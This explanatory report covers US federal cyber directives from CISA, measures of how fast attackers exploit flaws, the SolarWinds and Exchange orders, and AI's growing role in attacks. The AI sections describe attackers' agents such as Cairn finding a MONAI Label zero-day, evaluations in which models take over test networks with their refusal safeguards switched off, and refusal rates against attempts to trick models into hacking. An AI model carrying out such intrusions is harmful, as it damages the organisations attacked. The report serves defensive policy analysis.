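# Emergency cyber directives and the speed of AI-driven attacks

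## How a federal cyber directive works

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), watches over the computer networks of federal civilian agencies and can give those agencies orders. A binding operational directive sets a lasting rule, such as a deadline for repairs. An emergency directive deals with one urgent threat and usually gives agencies only days to respond. CISA's public list, *Cybersecurity Directives*, shows thirteen of each between May 2015 and August 2025, not counting supplements and guidance.

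### Flaws and repairs

Most directives concern software vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in a program that let an outsider make it do something its makers never intended. Heartbleed, which researchers found in 2014 in a widely used encryption library, let a remote attacker read user names and passwords from a server's memory. A public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each known flaw a number made up of a year and a serial number, such as CVE-2014-0160 for Heartbleed. Vendors, agencies and scanning tools can use this number to identify the same flaw even if they describe it differently.

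An organisation can deal with a flaw in three ways. It can install a patch, the corrected version of the software that the vendor releases. It can apply a mitigation, a setting or filter that blocks the attack but leaves the flaw in place. Or it can disconnect the system from the network. For old equipment, disconnecting it is often the only option left, because vendors eventually stop writing patches.

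Patching a flaw doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it. Someone who copied an administrator's password last week can still log in with it after the patch. Some directives therefore also require forensic triage, a quick search of a system for signs that an attacker got in before the repair. If the agency finds any, it has to evict the intruder by removing whatever they installed and changing the passwords and keys they could have taken.

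In 2021 CISA began the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a public list of flaws that attackers have already used, and ordered agencies to fix each one by a set date. The list is much shorter than the CVE catalog because attackers never exploit most of the flaws recorded there.

### Where the power comes from

Congress created the binding operational directive in the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020) defines it as a "compulsory direction to an agency" to protect federal information and systems from a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk. The power formally belongs to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must consult the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. The OMB director can revise or repeal a directive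 that departs from OMB policy. CISA drafts the directives, and its director signs them.

The Federal Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2015 added emergency directives a year later, with a higher threshold and wider powers. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary* (2018), the Secretary can issue one only when a threat, vulnerability or incident poses a "substantial threat" to an agency's information security. The Secretary may then tell the head of the agency to take "any lawful action" in running the affected system, which, as worded, includes switching it off. The Secretary must give reasons, say how long the order will last, keep that period as short as practicable and choose the least intrusive means that will work.

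Congress also lets the Secretary use the department's own intrusion detection and prevention tools against an imminent threat if the Secretary judges that neither kind of directive is likely to bring a timely response. The Secretary has to make that decision personally, warn the agency beforehand and notify Congress within seven days. These tools detect and block attacks but don't patch the vulnerable systems. Congress has amended the section three times since 2015, and the amendment notes in the U.S. Code show no change to the emergency power.

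### Whom the orders bind

Directives bind the civilian agencies of the executive branch. CISA was tracking 99 of these agencies at the time of *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. They ranged from the Department of Veterans Affairs to the Marine Mammal Commission, so the same order, with the same deadline, applies to a department with hundreds of thousands of staff and an office with a handful.

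The directives exempt two categories of systems. The first is national security systems, which serve intelligence work, military command, weapons or classified information. The second is systems run by or for the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, if a breach would have a debilitating effect on their mission. Congress excluded ordinary payroll systems from the first category, even those that pay soldiers.

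An emergency directive can cover a system that a contractor runs for an agency, but the order goes to the head of the agency, who then has to get the contractor to act. Binding operational directives also work through agencies. CISA's June 2026 directive on repair deadlines does not apply to federal contractors, as the law firm Wiley explained in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). CISA instead told agencies to review their contracts with the companies that support or operate their systems.

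Neither Act lets CISA do more than advise states, cities, hospitals and utilities. AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and electronics, reported that CISA "strongly encouraged" state and local bodies and infrastructure operators to adopt the same measures.

A directive can still hurt a private company that it does not address. In September 2017 DHS ordered agencies to find any products made by Kaspersky, the Russian security software firm, and plan their removal. The order bound only the agencies, but Kaspersky challenged it in court, and Congress soon wrote a ban into law.

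### One order from threat to close-out

GAO described five steps in issuing and carrying out a binding operational directive: identify the topic, develop and approve the order, distribute it, implement it and report, and close it out. GAO's audit did not cover emergency directives, so the account below describes the procedure for binding operational directives. A September 2016 directive on network equipment is a useful example, partly because it did not go smoothly.

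One directive began with a warning on 30 August 2016, when the DHS cyber operations centre published an analysis of hacking tools aimed at firewalls and of threats to Cisco security appliances and routers. Under the procedure, a warning like this goes to a discussion group of CISA staff, joined as needed by OMB, other agencies' technology chiefs and outside experts. The group decides whether an order is the right response, and someone writes up the risks, the likely attackers and the available fixes.

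CISA staff then draft the directive, and may test it with a few agencies to see whether the required actions are feasible. They send the draft to OMB, the department's lawyers and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's security standards. The law forbids directives that conflict with those standards, but NIST officials told GAO that DHS often contacted them only one to two weeks before issuing a directive and then did not use their technical comments. CISA officials acknowledged that coordination had been ad hoc, but said that some directives have to move fast, giving the 2016 one as an example. In March 2020, a month after the audit, DHS finalised a procedure that specified when NIST and others must be told about a draft.

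DHS issued the order on 27 September, four weeks after the warning. Staff are supposed to notify every affected agency by email and telephone within 24 hours after an order is signed.

Agencies then had 45 days to carry out all the fixes in the August analysis. An agency that could not finish in time had to file a plan explaining the obstacles and its interim protections, then report every 30 days until it was done. An agency must first know which of the affected devices it owns and where they are. CISA officials told GAO about further obstacles: large numbers of obsolete devices that agencies had to replace, devices that important operations depended on, and default settings that needed changing. After six months, agencies had dealt with about half of the devices. They reported finishing in October 2018, almost two years after the deadline.

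In the last step, CISA is supposed to confirm that every agency has met every requirement, and the Secretary then signs a completion letter. In this case, nobody outside the agencies checked. CISA scans federal systems from the internet, and its scans could not detect these devices because they were inside agency networks. It relied instead on the agencies' own statements that they had complied. GAO sampled twelve agencies and found that two could not demonstrate that they had completed the work. DHS nonetheless recorded the directive as complete across the government.

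Of the five directives that GAO examined, CISA verified compliance with two by scanning and relied on the agencies' own reports for the other three. Its officials said they had neither an automated way to look inside agency networks nor the staff to inspect them manually. GAO accepted that CISA could not check everything and asked it to check selectively, based on risk. According to GAO, CISA added that approach to its procedures in April 2021. CISA also runs a programme called Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, which supplies agencies with monitoring tools and dashboards and could in principle let CISA see inside their networks. GAO has since reviewed that programme and recommended that CISA address problems with the quality of its data.

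Emergency directives shorten this sequence. According to The Record's *CISA sunsets 10 emergency directives*, CISA uses them to make agencies patch particular flaws or stop activity that attackers are exploiting. The law requires the Secretary to keep their duration as short as practicable, but some of the ten that CISA retired together in January 2026 dated back to 2019. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Closes Ten Emergency Directives After Federal Cyber Reviews* reports that CISA retired them because agencies had either finished the required work or now had to do it under the standing KEV directive.

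### What happens to an agency that is late

Federal agencies are legally required to comply with a directive, but they are not fined if they fail to, and CISA has no sanction of its own to impose. The KEV directive of 2021, for example, required agencies to report which listed flaws they had fixed but did not penalise those that missed the deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

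CISA relies on pressure to get agencies to comply. Its staff compile monthly reports showing which agencies have complied, and can raise delays with senior officials at agencies that fall behind. They did so 22 times, at the level of chief information officer or above, between the first directive in 2015 and GAO's audit. CISA also briefs OMB every month and reports to Congress. Only OMB can apply financial pressure. The Senate committee report on the 2014 Act left enforcement with OMB, through its budget powers. OMB and the Secretary must tell Congress each year what they have done to hold agencies to account.

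People still disagree about whether this is enough. The DHS inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, concluded in September 2026 that CISA "lacks the authority necessary to require full and timely implementation" of its standing directives. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) summarises the evidence, which came from a December 2024 order on security settings for cloud software. Of 102 agencies, 88 had not put all the mandatory settings in place by the June 2025 deadline, and 78 still had not done so by February 2026.

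That is a poor record, though the measure is harsh because an agency that missed a single mandatory setting counts the same as one that ignored the order. The lack of a penalty also can't fully explain the record. The 2015 directive on critical flaws carried no fine either, yet agencies fixed roughly 2,500 of 3,600 such flaws within its 30-day limit. One difference is that CISA could see those flaws from outside the agencies' networks and sent each agency a weekly report of what it found.

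### Repair before harm

Time to exploit is the time between the disclosure of a flaw, or the release of a patch for it, and the first known attack that uses it. Time to repair runs from the same starting point until an organisation has patched, shielded or disconnected its vulnerable systems. If a patch comes out on day 0, attackers start using the flaw on day 5, and an agency finishes its repairs on day 21, the agency is exposed for 16 days while attackers are using the flaw.

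The problem is worse for a zero-day, a flaw that attackers use before a fix exists. Time to exploit, counted from the patch's release, is negative. If attacks began ten days before the patch, an agency that installs it three days after release has been exposed for thirteen days. A shorter deadline can reduce the three days but not the ten, so agencies also need forensic triage and eviction to find and remove attackers who got in before the patch.

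A directive can shorten only the time to repair, and only from the day CISA issues it. In 2016 the order came four weeks after the warning and allowed another 45 days, so agencies had at least 73 days to comply. CISA now sets shorter deadlines. On Tuesday 27 October 2026, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that agencies had two days to address flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. AI is part of the reason. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA linked its June 2026 directive to the number of flaws AI is uncovering and the shrinking time left to fix them. CISA (2026) said on the day of issue that the directive has agencies fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off the rest.

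Neither clock measures harm directly. The first known attack may hit a company on another continent, and a given agency may face the same attack weeks later or never. Attackers may also have used the flaw before anyone noticed, in which case the recorded time to exploit is too long. To prevent harm, an agency needs to close the flaw and remove anyone who has already come through it before they steal or break something that matters. An agency that patches on the last permitted day and reports full compliance can still be harmed if an intruder arrived the week before, while one that patches a year late can escape harm if no attacker happens to try.

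## How fast attackers now exploit a software flaw

Mandiant, Google's break-in investigation unit, publishes the most quoted figures on time to exploit. The average was 63 days in 2018–19, 32 days in 2021–22 and 5 days in 2023, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*. It fell to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, and Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, put it at about −7 days in 2025. Taken literally, this means the typical attack now starts a week before anyone can install a fix, so no repair deadline could be short enough to prevent it.

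The mean of −7 days can mislead, because one very early attack can outweigh many later ones. Suppose attackers first used nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth flaw 115 days before it. The mean would be −7, although an agency that patched within four days would have beaten the attackers to nine of the ten. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reported that Mandiant's analysts studied 138 flaws disclosed in 2023, and that attackers had used 97 of them before a patch existed and 41 only afterwards. A larger share of zero-days, the flaws used before a patch exists, lowers the mean even if attackers take as long as ever to exploit the other flaws. A patching deadline can help only with those other flaws.

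VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited flaws, reports very different figures. In 2025, the median flaw joined its list of exploited vulnerabilities 120 days after the flaw's CVE entry appeared, and in the first half of 2026 the median was 80 days (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). VulnCheck counts from the CVE entry instead of the patch, and it includes every flaw for which evidence of an attack turned up in the period, however old the flaw. In 2025 it listed 884 flaws and CISA listed 245, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026). A third of VulnCheck's 2026 additions were in software that runs websites, many of them in WordPress plugins.

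VulnCheck also tracks the share of listed flaws that attackers were exploiting by the day the CVE entry was published. That share was 23.6% in 2024, rose to about 29% in 2025 and fell to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. The CVE date only approximates the disclosure date, as Garrity acknowledged in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026).

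A third measure is the time until CISA lists the flaw. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* shows the median falling from 8.5 days to 5 and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. This measure partly reflects CISA's own speed, and CISA was the first to report exploitation for only 19 of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added in early 2026.

All of these intervals have shortened, but none gives an agency a number of days it can count on. The number of flaws exploited quickly may be more useful for setting deadlines, and it had barely grown by June 2026. About 200 flaws reached VulnCheck's list within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, which Garrity described as in line with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024.

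Mandiant does not attribute the change to AI either. Kutscher, who runs its consulting business, wrote that 2025 was not the year AI directly caused breaches, and that most successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures. Criminals had also sped up by dividing the work. In 2022, a group that broke into a network typically took more than eight hours to pass its access to a second group, such as a ransomware gang. In 2025 the median was 22 seconds, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in.

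The evidence that AI has changed the pace comes almost entirely from 2026.

### Finding unknown flaws

An attacker who can find unknown flaws cheaply has more zero-days to use. Amazon published the clearest live case on 20 November 2026.

On 10 September Amazon's threat researchers found a server that an attacker had left open to the internet without a login. It was running Cairn, an open-source framework in which AI agents carry out penetration tests, the authorised break-ins that companies buy to check their defences. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon could read the full history of prompts and output. The attacker had given the agents the addresses of servers at East Asian universities and told them to "obtain shell access", the ability to run commands on a machine. The campaign lasted about 48 hours.

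Most of the agents' attempts failed. They spent about 16 hours and 148 steps on one university's database and tried more than 30,000 password combinations on another server, both without success. The third target ran MONAI Label, an open-source tool for labelling medical images. About 11 minutes after they began to map the application, the agents had found a previously unreported flaw and were writing files to the server. They then took over the server completely.

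The attacker then used the same flaw against a second university, according to Greig (2026) in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*. Amazon has high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day because its researchers found no fix, advisory or earlier mention of it. It has only moderate confidence in a link to China, which it inferred from the language of the prompts, the server's time zone and the choice of targets.

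The later dates matter more for federal orders than the 11 minutes that made the headlines. Ferris (2026) reports in *Cairn AI agents found a MONAI Label zero-day on their own* that the project patched the flaw on 18 November, about ten weeks after the attack. The time to exploit, counted from the patch, was about −70 days. CISA listed the flaw on 23 November and gave agencies until 26 November, Thanksgiving Day. An agency that met the deadline could still have run the vulnerable software for eleven weeks after the first known attack.

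MONAI Label was probably an easier target than a commercial firewall, because fewer people had searched it for mistakes. Controlled tests give a better idea of how models do on harder software. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, uses a set of challenges called FrontierCyber, in which a model must reach a concrete goal on real software or hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are a loose guide to difficulty. SecurityWeek reported that GPT-6 Astra also found two zero-days on its own in a separate evaluation that used recently disclosed flaws.

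### Turning a patch into an attack

Once a vendor releases a patch, attackers can study what it changed. A deadline can make a difference here because the agency and the attacker start on the same day. The 2026 evidence is thinnest for attacks that follow a patch. According to SecurityWeek, GPT-6 Astra made a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The score shows that the skill exists, but not how soon real attackers will use it against real targets. VulnCheck's count of quickly exploited flaws was flat, but it covers only the months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

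An older finding suggests that writing attack code faster need not lead to faster attacks. Mandiant's analysts, studying flaws from 2023, found no consistent link between when working attack code was published and when attackers first used the flaw, Help Net Security reported. When attackers waited for a patch, they were most likely to strike within a month of its release. Writing the code was evidently not the only thing delaying them. Attackers also need a reason to use a flaw and enough targets worth the effort. AI may loosen that limit too, since an attacker who pays a few dollars for computing time can afford to go after smaller victims.

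### Running many intrusions at once

Skilled intruders are scarce, and each can work on only so many networks. The best evidence on what models can do without them comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute designed to be its hardest. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no deliberate weak route for the model to find, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design.

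The models had one objective, to gain administrative control of the network's research section, and received no further help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

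The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public models refuse such work. The network had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal services that the designers had meant to shield. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models had no login credentials but began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. But the network was small, with no cloud accounts and no real users to trick, so it offered fewer ways in than an ordinary company does. AISI describes the results as a lower bound.

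Because of the head start, the test is better evidence of how fast an intruder can spread than of how fast one can get in. The speed of spread still matters for federal directives. If an agency patches 99 gateways on time and one late, an intruder who enters through the late one may need less than a day to reach the agency's most important systems, at least if nobody is monitoring the network.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, an easier and weakly defended test network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, AISI reported. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its estimate of 8 months the previous November. Newer models have already exceeded the February trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

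Criminals and spies already use such agents, though nobody has published a reliable count of how often. Greig lists several cases from the autumn of 2026. The FBI warned about Artex, a tool that can connect to any large language model and automate several phases of an intrusion. Attackers used Artex on South Korean and Japanese financial institutions, and Microsoft linked it to Chinese state-backed hackers in an attack on ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. Google saw attackers use Cairn against American aerospace companies. Amazon's security chief noted that the agents in the MONAI Label campaign ran for 16 hours "without breaks, sleep, or working-hour constraints".

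It is harder to judge how soon such attackers will have a model as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's safeguards stop many of them. In the company's tests, GPT-6 Astra declined 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Safeguards are much less effective on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on cyber skills, and AISI later found that the gap had narrowed. AISI said this finding covers progress up to February 2026 and does not predict whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps since then.

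### What a 43-day half-life leaves open

Verizon, the American telecoms company, publishes a yearly study of breaches that measures how long defenders take to patch software flaws. In the 2026 edition, the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, CyberScoop reported. The figures on exploited flaws draw on more than a billion repair records from Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanners.

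A simple model estimates exposure from the median. If organisations fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every *h* days, the share still vulnerable after *t* days is 2^(−t/h). The table compares Verizon's two medians with the half-life needed to fix 90% of systems in three days, a demanding target.

| Days after the clock starts | Still open, half-life 32 days | Still open, half-life 43 days | Still open, half-life 0.9 days |
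|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 95% | 10% |
| 14 | 74% | 80% | under 0.01% |
| 30 | 52% | 62% | practically none |

The last column comes from solving 2^(−3/h) = 0.1, which gives h = 3/log₂10, or about 0.9 days, some 48 times faster than the 2025 median. The first row shows that going back from 43 days to 32 would hardly change what is still open after three days, so an organisation can't meet a three-day deadline by doing its usual patching somewhat faster. It has to do something else in the first hours, such as blocking the attack with a filter or taking the system offline.

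The model has serious limits. It assumes that repairs proceed at a constant rate, which would leave only 0.3% of systems vulnerable after a year. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38% the year before. Repair must therefore start faster and then slow sharply, probably because routine updates reach ordinary machines but miss old or forgotten ones. The 43-day median may also leave out flaws that nobody finished fixing, in which case it understates how long repair takes. It covers more than 13,000 varied organisations, some of which repair far faster than others, and federal agencies work under orders that most of the others do not. The model also gives every machine equal weight, although leaving one gateway open can matter more than patching a thousand laptops.

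### Flaws that attackers ignore, and other ways in

Attackers had exploited about 1% of the flaws published in 2025 by the end of that year, according to VulnCheck (2026), and Rapid7 puts the figure at 0.8%. VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, because CVE entries grew by 45% over the previous six months and exploited flaws by only 10%. An order to fix everything within three days would waste most of the effort, which is a good argument for sorting flaws by risk, as CISA's June 2026 directive does. Garrity warns that the ratio could still climb, since attackers often start exploiting a flaw months or years after its publication.

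Software flaws were the most common way for intruders to get in, accounting for 31% of the incidents in Verizon's 2026 study, compared with 13% for stolen passwords, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). Mandiant found nearly the same share for flaws, 32%, in its 2025 investigations, followed by phone calls that tricked staff (11%) and access left over from an earlier break-in (10%). Patching every flaw would not have stopped roughly two thirds of these intrusions at the first step, although it could have slowed some of them later.

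### Defenders with the same tools

Software makers can use the same models to find flaws in their own code. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude models to look for flaws in other people's software so that the makers can fix them. By May the company had counted 23,019 findings. By the middle of the year, Garrity could trace only 126 of them to published CVE entries, and attackers had exploited one of those. In a wider set of 1,061 flaws credited to AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. He concluded that the models had so far helped defenders more than attackers, and that the evidence did not justify the level of alarm.

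His numbers support the first half of that claim better than the second. The 1,061 flaws are those whose finders reported them and credited AI, so they come mostly from people trying to get software fixed. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI has good reason to keep it secret. Amazon learned how the MONAI Label flaw was found only because someone forgot to put a password on a server.

Finding a flaw first also protects nobody until the vendor writes a patch and its customers install it. According to *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026* (Ullrich, 2026), Microsoft's release that month covered 622 flaws, not counting another 427 in the code behind its Edge browser, and attackers were already using two of them. *Security Stagflation*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS), reports that the median organisation faced about 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier and took longer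 to fix them. Some programmes that take in flaw reports, including cURL's, shut because they could not clear the backlog. The same patching teams must also fix the flaws that a defender's AI finds before an attacker does.

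## The SolarWinds and Exchange orders, 2020–2021

In December 2020 CISA issued an emergency directive on Orion, a network monitoring tool from SolarWinds, and in March 2021 it issued another on Exchange, Microsoft's email server. Federal agencies reported meeting deadlines of a few days to disconnect or patch the affected machines, but some took more than seven months to work out whether intruders were still inside.

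### An update that carried the attack

Administrators use SolarWinds' Orion software to monitor and manage the devices on a network. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) cites SolarWinds' chief executive as saying that intruders entered the company's systems as early as January 2019. They first put test code into Orion, then from February 2020 hid a back door, which gives outsiders secret access, in a file that SolarWinds shipped with its regular updates between late March and early June. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

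The back door did nothing for about two weeks after a customer installed it. It then gathered information about the system and, at some customers, sent it to the intruders' server. The intruders used this information to decide which customers to pursue. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a tainted update and that the intruders compromised fewer than 100 of them, including several federal agencies.

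CISA called the larger of these two groups "exposed" and the smaller "compromised". In March 2021 its acting director, Brandon Wales, and its head of cybersecurity, Eric Goldstein, confirmed to Congress that nine federal agencies had been compromised (Wales and Goldstein, 2021, *Modernizing the Federal Civilian Approach to Cybersecurity*). In many of the known cases the intruders seemed to want unclassified email, which they reached in Microsoft's Office 365 cloud by abusing the systems that check users' identities.

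Customers had installed the back door by patching Orion promptly, which is the usual remedy. Some older releases did not contain it, so an agency that had fallen behind on updates could be safer from this attack than one that had kept up. Those releases had other known flaws, according to CISA's *Emergency Directive 21-01 Older Supplemental Guidance* (2020). Agencies also had no clean version to install when CISA first acted on 13 December. SolarWinds released its first patch two days later, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Weathering the Storm* (2021).

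A clean version of Orion would also not have stopped an intruder who had already used the back door to create accounts or copy the passwords stored in the software. Wales estimated that about 30% of victims had never run Orion, as Nextgov's *The Hack Roundup* (2021) reported, and some of the Office 365 break-ins happened before the tainted updates.

### The orders on Orion

CISA issued Emergency Directive 21-01 on a Sunday and added to it four times over the next four months. The main demands, from CISA's *ED 21-01* and the older guidance, were these:

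| Issued | What agencies had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2020 | Disconnect or switch off Orion; remove intruders' accounts; report | Disconnect immediately; report by noon on 14 December |
| 18 December 2020 | Keep tainted versions disconnected, isolate their backups, search for signs of intruders | None stated |
| 30 December 2020 | Update every other copy of Orion still on the network | 31 December |
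| 6 January 2021 | Carry out forensic analysis; meet new conditions for running Orion; file two status reports | Reports on 19 and 25 January |
| 22 April 2021 | Where an intruder had gone beyond the back door, find and evict them | 16 July, or 90 days after a later discovery |

Before disconnecting their Orion servers, the first order required agencies with trained staff to copy the servers' memory or disks and check stored network traffic for odd connections. Cutting the power erases evidence in a machine's memory, so CISA later explained that "disconnected" meant off the network but still switched on, if the agency could make a copy or was hiring someone who could. Agencies without the skills went straight to disconnecting. Each department's chief information officer then had to attest that the machines were off the network or powered down.

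CISA also told agencies to assume that intruders had compromised every machine Orion monitored, and to rebuild those machines after removing the intruders' accounts. A department that monitored its whole network with Orion might have had to rebuild most of it. On 6 January, CISA replaced this requirement with one that depended on what each agency found.

An agency that had run a tainted version of Orion, but could show that the back door had only sent signals to its makers, could rebuild its Orion servers, reset every account they had used and resume using the software. An agency with evidence of further activity had to keep the servers disconnected and consult CISA. An agency that could neither analyse its systems nor search them for known signs of compromise had to assume it had been breached and find a contractor to investigate.

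Agencies that chose to run Orion had to formally accept the remaining risk. CISA warned them that the intruders had long had access to SolarWinds' build process and were well placed to find further flaws in the software. The agencies had to keep 180 days of logs in a separate system, cut Orion off from the public internet and install new Orion updates within 48 hours. The 48-hour rule meant trusting SolarWinds' update channel again, though the National Security Agency had examined the version that agencies were to start from.

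Each agency had to find the Orion servers that cloud companies and other contractors ran on its behalf, and had to question those companies itself. The orders did not bind the electric utilities that also used Orion.

### Web shells on Exchange servers

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft released fixes, outside its normal schedule, for flaws in the Exchange servers that organisations run themselves. Attackers had been using the flaws since at least January. The White House later blamed hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. The first flaw let an outsider connect to the server as though it trusted them, and others let the intruder gain more privileges and install web shells. A web shell is a small script that lets someone control a web server remotely. It doesn't depend on the flaw used to install it, so an intruder could keep using a server after an agency had patched it.

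CISA issued Emergency Directive 21-02 the next day and set a deadline of noon on Friday 5 March for reports. *ED 21-02* (2021) required agencies to find all their Exchange servers and, if they had the expertise, carry out forensic triage before doing anything else. Agencies that found no sign of an intruder had to patch immediately. Those that found signs, or lacked the expertise to look, had to disconnect their servers and wait for CISA's permission to rebuild them. Losing email for weeks is harder on a department than losing a monitoring tool, so this rule gave agencies a strong reason to have investigators available.

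On 31 March CISA wrote that agencies had responded successfully, but some compromises might have gone unnoticed. By noon on 5 April agencies had to run two new Microsoft tools on every server that had been online since 1 January, one to search the logs for traces of the attack and one to scan for malware. They then had to repeat the malware scan weekly for four weeks. By 28 June they had to put a firewall in front of each server, replace unsupported software, restrict the powerful accounts that Exchange creates and arrange to keep 180 days of logs where feasible.

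Two weeks later Microsoft patched other Exchange flaws, which the March updates did not fix, according to CISA's *Apply Microsoft April 2021 Security Update* (2021). CISA knew of no attacks that used these flaws, but attackers could now study the patch. On 13 April CISA ordered agencies to install the fix before 12:01 a.m. on 16 April or take the servers off their networks. As far as CISA knew, agencies could still finish before the first attack, which had not been possible under the March order.

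Outside the federal government, web shells stayed on many servers. On 9 April, more than five weeks after the first patch, the Justice Department obtained a warrant to remove them from victims' machines in the United States.

### What agencies reported

CISA described compliance with the SolarWinds order in two ways. On 10 March 2021 Wales and Goldstein told the House that within 72 hours agencies had taken offline 100% of the devices running affected versions. Eight days later Wales (2021), in *Understanding and Responding to the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack*, told the Senate that 100% of the agencies "that reported using" an affected version had done so. The Senate wording is safer because it leaves out agencies that didn't know they had Orion or didn't tell CISA. Neither statement shows how many agencies met the original deadline of noon the next day.

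A CISA official gave GAO a more modest account, saying that most agencies with affected versions had completed the required steps and reported back. The accounts may differ because those steps went well beyond disconnecting Orion.

GAO also collected the reports that 23 large civilian agencies had sent to CISA. Nobody had checked these answers independently.

| Question on SolarWinds | Yes | No | Not applicable, unsure or no answer |
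|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agency see unusual activity on its networks? | 5 | 14 | 4 |
| Did it carry out forensic analysis? | 18 | 0 | 5 |
| Did it have enough log data to understand the past 180 days? | 11 | 6 | 6 |

An agency that had never run a tainted version could properly answer "not applicable" or leave a question blank, so the last column doesn't show that agencies disobeyed. The more worrying result is that six of the 17 agencies that answered yes or no to the question about log data didn't have enough. Only five agencies saw unusual activity, so at least one of those six must have reported seeing nothing or given no answer. Without enough log data, an agency that saw nothing can't tell whether there was no intruder or it failed to record one.

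The Exchange results look much better. All 23 agencies reported that they had done the forensic triage required by the first order, and all had patched or disconnected their affected servers. A senior CISA official told GAO that agencies with affected servers had completed the required steps and submitted their scan results. None of the 24 largest agencies (the 23 plus the Defense Department) declared a major incident over Exchange, while five had over SolarWinds.

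Agencies had an easier job with Exchange than with SolarWinds. A working patch existed before the order, and Microsoft and CISA could tell them fairly precisely what traces to look for. But the agencies' triage in early March evidently didn't settle whether intruders remained, because CISA had them check again four weeks later with better tools.

Independent checks on how agencies carried out the orders were rare. In January 2021, the inspector general of the Securities and Exchange Commission began reviewing how the commission had carried out the SolarWinds order. The office finished in August, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Final Management Letter* (2021), but kept the findings confidential because they contained sensitive details of the commission's systems.

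### Missing logs

A log records what happens on a system, such as who signed in and which machines connected to which. Investigators need logs from the time of the break-in, but the SolarWinds intruders had been inside for months before anyone noticed. Some agencies told GAO that they had kept logs for 90 or 180 days, and others had kept none.

On 13 December 2020, a 90-day log reached back to 14 September and a 180-day log to 16 June. SolarWinds had distributed the tainted updates from late March to early June, so an agency that installed one in April would have had no record of the back door's first weeks, even if it had followed the 180-day rule that CISA later imposed on Orion users. For Exchange, a 90-day log was long enough to cover the earliest known attack, since on the day of the order it reached back to early December.

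Of the 12 agencies that gave GAO reviews of their own response, eight said gaps in their network and log coverage had kept them from responding quickly. Five said they had needed to buy new tools or reconfigure old ones. The other 12 large agencies had not finished or supplied a review, so more agencies may have had the same problems.

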